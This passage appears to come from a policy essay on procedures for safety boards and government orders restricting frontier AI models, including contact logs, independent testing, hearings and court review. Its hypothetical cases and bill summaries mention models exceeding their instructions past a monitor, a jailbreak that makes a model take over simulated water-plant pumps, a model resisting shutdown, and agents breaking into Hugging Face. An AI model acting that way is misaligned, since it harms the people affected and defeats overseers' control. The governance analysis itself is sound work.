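Take the earlier example of a safety board that wants to delay a model for a month because it exceeded its instructions in 3 percent of test tasks. The head of sales and an investor both ask the chief executive to release it on Friday. Under the rules, the chief executive has to log both conversations:

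| Speaker | Setting | Outcome wanted | Reason given | New safety facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of sales | Lunch, Tuesday | Release on Friday | A large customer may sign with a competitor | None |
| Investor | Phone call, Tuesday evening | Release on Friday | The same customer | None |

The chief executive decides to release the model anyway and writes that monitoring will catch most of the errors. The safety board replies that the monitor caught 41 of 60 errors in tests. If users gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it would exceed its instructions in about 30,000 of them, and the monitor would miss about 9,500.

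The directors receive this exchange by Wednesday. They can see that on Tuesday the chief executive heard two commercial arguments and no new safety evidence, and they can ask whether 9,500 missed errors a day is acceptable. They might still approve the release if the errors are trivial, such as correcting a typo in a file the user had not mentioned, but they would have seen the board's figures first.

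### Delay, candor and corridor conversations

One objection is that the rules would slow companies down. The log should take little time. The FCC estimates 45 minutes for each of its disclosure filings, so at that rate 40 contacts about a release would take 30 hours of staff time, spread over several people. The 48-hour wait is a bigger drawback, because a competitor might release first. But it applies only when an executive overrules the safety board, and never when the company wants to delay or withdraw a model.

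The risk to frank discussion is more serious. The FAA panel found that reviewers and other engineers at Boeing hesitated to work together on compliance questions, and that some people saw a heated technical argument as interference. AI engineers might likewise stop giving informal advice if they thought every remark would go in a log that a court could later obtain. Lawyers might tell them to write entries so bland that nobody could learn from them.

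The rules reduce this problem by leaving early technical work and the safety board's own discussions out of the log. They could also let the outside reader keep the names of employees who raise safety concerns confidential, while the concerns go to the board. The panel similarly recommended that Boeing make clear that reviewers can mentor engineers without interfering. Some candor would probably still be lost, but the rules are meant to make people such as sales managers less willing to lobby safety reviewers in private.

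People can also avoid the log by talking in a corridor. The panel heard of cases in which Boeing and FAA managers made agreements that overruled the reviewers without consulting them, and those conversations would not have appeared in a log kept by the reviewers. The model rules therefore also cover the executive who makes the final decision. Two people who both want to hide a conversation can still do so, but the outside reader can compare the log with calendars and ask each decision-maker separately who approached them.

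The reader can also look for decisions that changed without an explanation. If the safety board's draft on Monday recommends a delay, its final version on Thursday recommends release, and nobody ran a new test in between, the reader knows which days to ask about. This works only if the company keeps the drafts.

Unspoken pressure is harder to detect. An employee who knows that everyone's bonus depends on a Friday release will feel pressure to meet that date even if nobody mentions it. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022. An AI company could stop tying safety reviewers' bonuses to revenue or release dates, but many reviewers would probably still own shares in the company.

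## A procedure for government decisions on frontier models

A government agency could adopt many of the protections proposed for company safety boards, and a court could also review its decision. One workable procedure would combine a log of contacts, independent testing, a short emergency order, a hearing and court review. The time limits in the example below are illustrative, since no agency has tried them on a frontier model.

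Suppose a developer releases a model on a Thursday. The next Monday, the chief executive of a rival company, which will release its own new model next month, phones the Commerce Secretary. She says her engineers have found a prompt that made the model take control of the pumps in a simulated water plant in 14 of 20 attempts. She wants the department to take the model off the market.

### The first day

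If an executive calls the Secretary early one morning to report a flaw in another company's model, the Secretary should take the call, because the flaw may be real. By 10 a.m., the Secretary's office logs who called, what she said about the model, what she asked for and what her company stands to gain. By noon, the caller uses a secure channel to send the prompt that she says exposes the flaw, with a signed statement of which version her engineers tested and how. The department immediately passes all of this to a few named engineers at the model's developer.

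A log could discourage people from reporting real dangers. The risk is greatest for the developer's own employees, who could lose their jobs, so the department should record what they say but hide their names from the developer and the public. A rival company has less to fear and may profit from the restriction it wants. Some rivals might still stay silent to avoid a public quarrel, so the department could delay publishing a rival's name until it decides the case, as long as it tells the developer at once.

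At 1 p.m., two CAISI engineers who have not worked with either company start testing. They run the prompt 100 times each on the public version of the developer's model and on two comparable models, the caller's current one and a third company's. By early Tuesday, they have found that the prompt worked 31 times on the developer's model, six times on the caller's and four times on the third company's.

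Testing competing models takes longer, but it shows whether the developer's model is unusually dangerous. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the June order against Anthropic, repeated the company's objection that the same jailbreak worked on other companies' models, which the government did not act against. Testing those models could have confirmed or refuted this claim within a day or so.

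At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the Secretary issues a 10-day emergency order. It turns off the model's ability to operate other computer systems but leaves the rest of the model available. The order includes brief reasons and the test result that would end it.

If attackers were already using the prompt, 24 hours would be too long to wait. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis that favors restricting dangerous models, warn that normal agency procedure may be too slow for AI. In an emergency, the Secretary could therefore issue the order at 9:15 on Monday, before any testing, but it would expire after 72 hours unless the tests supported it. A false alarm could still take a product off the market for three days, which might tempt some rivals to raise one. The signed statement should deter some of them, because it is a crime to knowingly lie to federal officials about something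 that matters to their decision.

### The developer's access to the evidence

On Wednesday, the developer receives the test logs and any other unclassified evidence. *Ralls v. CFIUS*, the 2014 wind farm case, shows that the government can share such evidence without revealing classified information.

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and near airspace that the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected, and President Barack Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met with officials and answered their questions, but the officials had not shown the company the evidence against it.

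The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough, because Ralls could not rebut concerns it had not heard. But the government had to share only the unclassified evidence.

In the example, the developer would see the rival's statement and CAISI's results. An intelligence report that a foreign group is already using the prompt would stay sealed, but the department could give the developer an unclassified summary.

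*Ralls* has several limits. The court gave the company a chance to respond but did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. CFIUS and the President also had months to consider the case, whereas in an emergency the government may be able to act first and share its evidence afterwards. And the right to see unclassified evidence does little to help a developer if nearly all the evidence is classified. A statute could let a lawyer with a security clearance read the classified evidence on the developer's behalf.

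Ralls also owned the wind farms already. A developer with paying customers has a similar argument, but a developer still waiting for permission to release a model may have no property that due process protects. Mark and Scher consider the due process concerns about approval rules negligible, though they advise regulators to define when a developer becomes entitled to proceed.

Finally, *Ralls* covers only evidence that officials relied on. An official persuaded by a phone call could say that they relied entirely on other material, and *Ralls* might not require anyone to disclose the call. The log is meant to ensure that such calls are disclosed.

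### The docket and earlier contacts

On Thursday, the department opens a public docket with the order, a summary of the tests and the log entry. Customers, researchers and other developers can comment until Sunday.

The docket must not include details that would help someone attack a water plant. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that officials should protect such details with "specific, targeted restrictions" and publish safer information, such as the criteria for a review. Even a summary can help attackers work out where to look. Until the developer fixes the flaw, the public version could say only that the prompt affects "industrial equipment".

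The ban on private contact should start when someone first asks an official to restrict a named model or when testing begins, whichever comes first. In the example, it would start with Monday's call. Starting it on Thursday would encourage companies to lobby before then. People can still phone officials with urgent warnings, but officials must log the calls and tell the developer about them.

When the docket opens, each official involved also lists any contacts they had about the model in the previous 90 days. The list might show that the rival's lobbyist had lunch with the Secretary's chief of staff three weeks earlier and called the developer careless. Officials may forget some conversations or leave them out. A company could also lobby months earlier for a general testing standard that a competitor is likely to fail. Publishing the proposed standard for comment would at least give the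 competitor a chance to object.

### The hearing and the decision

On Saturday, the developer changes its filters. CAISI's engineers test the model again on Sunday, and the prompt now works in five of 100 attempts.

The hearing is on Monday, a week after the call. The department borrows an administrative law judge from another agency, so the judge does not work for the Secretary and had no part in the investigation. The CAISI engineers testify but may not privately advise the judge or the Secretary. The judge closes the hearing to the public when witnesses discuss the prompt.

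The developer's lawyer asks one of the rival's engineers what she counted as a successful attempt. She says her team gave the model three tries per attempt and counted a success if any of them worked. If each try has a 31 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.69³, or about 67 percent. So the rival had honestly reported its figure of 14 in 20, or 70 percent, but the Secretary had probably understood it to mean that the prompt worked on 70 percent of tries.

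A hearing on a week's notice favors companies with large legal teams. The department could help a small developer by accepting most evidence in writing and paying for an independent technical adviser. The process would still be harder for a startup than for Google. But without a formal process, the advantage goes to companies whose chief executives can reach the Secretary by phone, and a startup can hire a lawyer more easily than it can get that access.

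On Wednesday, the judge recommends ending the order because the three models now perform about equally. The Secretary has until Friday morning, when the order expires, to accept the recommendation or explain in writing why it is wrong. The decision has a public summary and a sealed annex, which contains the prompt and any classified evidence. The summary gives the reasons for the decision, lists the contacts, and describes what kind of information is in the annex and why it is secret.

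### Court review

Suppose the Secretary instead extends the order for 30 days. The developer sues that afternoon, and the court must rule within two weeks. The judges receive the whole record, including the annex and the log.

Judges usually defer to officials on security risks, so they would probably not decide whether a 5 percent success rate is too dangerous. But they would expect the Secretary to explain why the department restricted this model and not the caller's model, where the prompt worked slightly more often. If the Secretary had no good answer, the judges could set the order aside. They probably wouldn't find out about a second call that the Secretary had kept off the log.

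The developer should also be able to ask a judge to suspend the emergency order during the first 10 days. Otherwise the government could impose a series of short orders that all expired before a court could hear a case.

### What an agency could do without Congress

The Commerce Department could adopt much of this procedure by itself. It could log calls, test competing models, show developers the unclassified evidence, keep testers from privately advising the Secretary, and publish its reasons. It already has agreements with the leading developers to test their models, so it could start with those companies.

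But a voluntary policy would have serious weaknesses. The Secretary could waive it when it mattered most, and it would not bind the White House. If the department broke its own policy when it imposed export controls, the developer would have little chance of winning in court, because Congress has exempted those controls from ordinary judicial review.

Only Congress can give the department clear power to restrict a model's release within the United States. Mark and Scher also conclude that a system for approving models would need new legislation. The table shows what the statute would have to add to existing law.

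| Gap in existing law | What the statute should say |
|---|---|
| No law requires a formal hearing about a model | The Secretary decides "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", except for a short emergency order |
| The APA's hearing rules exempt decisions based solely on tests, and military and foreign affairs functions | Those exemptions do not apply to decisions about frontier models |
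| Testers may privately advise on a first-time license | Separation of functions applies to every license and order, and testers may not privately advise the Secretary |
| The ban on private contact may start only with the notice of a hearing | The ban starts with the first request to restrict a named model, or with testing if that comes first |
| Outsiders who are not parties risk little by breaking the ban | The government can fine anyone who knowingly breaks it |
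| It is uncertain how far the ban covers the White House | White House staff must follow the ban and log their contacts with companies about the model |
| Export controls avoid most of these rules | Officials may not use another power to get around this procedure, and courts can review every order |

The quoted phrase matters most because it makes the proceeding formal. If a statute required only a "hearing", the government could argue that an informal meeting was enough. The rule for White House staff might face a constitutional challenge, and a rule covering the President personally certainly would.

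### Two bills before Congress

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 would let the government restrict dangerous models. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

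| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue an order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Grounds | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened outside testing |
| Evidence for the developer | Everything the Secretary relied on, at a hearing | No provision |
| Review inside government | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Petition to the same Secretary; no answer within five days counts as a refusal |
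| Court review | Generally only after a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Publication | Final orders, with explained redactions | A report to Congress |
| Rule on private contact | None | None |
| Public docket for the case | None | None |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order before any technical assessment. The Secretary would first have to hear from the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it.

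The developer's right to the evidence looks broader than the right in *Ralls*, because the bill makes no exception for classified information. The Secretary would also have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the right covers only information the Secretary relied on, so the rival's phone call could stay secret. The bill lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer and does not exclude people who investigated the case. It also does not state that the hearing must be "on the record", so the APA's ban on private contact might not apply.

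A provisional order could last up to 45 days, compared with the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, and courts generally could not review one until a final order replaced it. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, an ordinary legal challenge might never be possible. The bill preserves claims that the law itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a company could sue because officials had withheld evidence in its case.

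The bill would, however, close much of the export-control gap. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials imposed a restriction for that reason in any other way. Officials might try to avoid the emergency-order process by giving another reason, such as a danger that is serious but not imminent.

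The bill also creates a confidential channel for reporting "critical safety incidents". These include stolen model weights, loss of control and harm that has already happened, so a prompt that has worked only in a simulation might not qualify. The channel also does not prevent the chief executive from phoning the Secretary directly.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Secretary could act only after a real incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unexpectedly causing at least 10 deaths. The Act would not cover the example, because the rival found the flaw through testing. Requiring an incident would make it harder for a competitor to get a model shut down with an alarming demonstration, but it could also force the government to wait until someone attacks a water plant. A developer could go to court sooner than under the other bill, but it would have no right to a hearing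 on the order or to see the evidence.

Both bills could still change. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

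### Other proposals to prevent favoritism

The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it wants mandatory disclosure and court review whichever legal authority the government uses. It suggests Congress might also be able to override a restriction. It worries about favoritism in access as well as in bans. For example, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats.

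Its article does not say exactly what the government would have to disclose. If officials published only their orders and reasons, the public would not know who had asked for the orders. A congressional override would be a weak safeguard. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally had to pass a law to cancel an executive action, and the President could veto that law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for safeguards before the government restricted his company's models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June letter, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Rozenshtein quotes his call for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

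A policy framework from Anthropic (2026) gives some options for limiting a government agency's power to restrict frontier models. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a restriction, and any emergency measure would end after a set period unless the court upheld it. The agency could be limited to acting on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

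Under the strictest version, the rival's phone call could not lead directly to a restriction, because an evaluation would first have to find a significant risk. This would make lobbying the Secretary less useful. But companies might lobby the evaluators, and the government might have to leave a dangerous model on the market if an evaluator missed the flaw. The framework's listed safeguards do not include a rule on private contact.

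Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. The framework would exempt developers that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion a year on AI research. That should protect most startups, but not a well-funded challenger.

### The case against licensing

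Some critics of the June order distrust any government control over releases. The R Street Institute warned that officials could now use export controls against any company that became "inconvenient". It also argued that such controls do not suit a model used over the internet, since users can hide their location and Americans can pass its answers to foreigners.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the order because the government had not announced it or explained its legal basis, and because developers could not have predicted it. It also said the government should treat similar models alike. Published criteria, comparison tests and written reasons would address much of this criticism, and Cato itself asked Congress to pass a framework for AI.

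A good procedure could still make the government's power to restrict models more dangerous. Officials may restrict more models if courts and the public trust the process, and a temporary emergency power could gradually become a requirement to get permission before every release. Londoño likewise warns that the White House's voluntary testing could become as prescriptive as licensing.

The objection is strongest against a license for every new model, because the developer must wait even if nobody has found anything wrong. It is weaker against short emergency orders, since the government has already forced a model off the market without a hearing. Congress could limit the risk by authorizing only emergency orders and making that authority expire after three years unless Congress votes to renew it.
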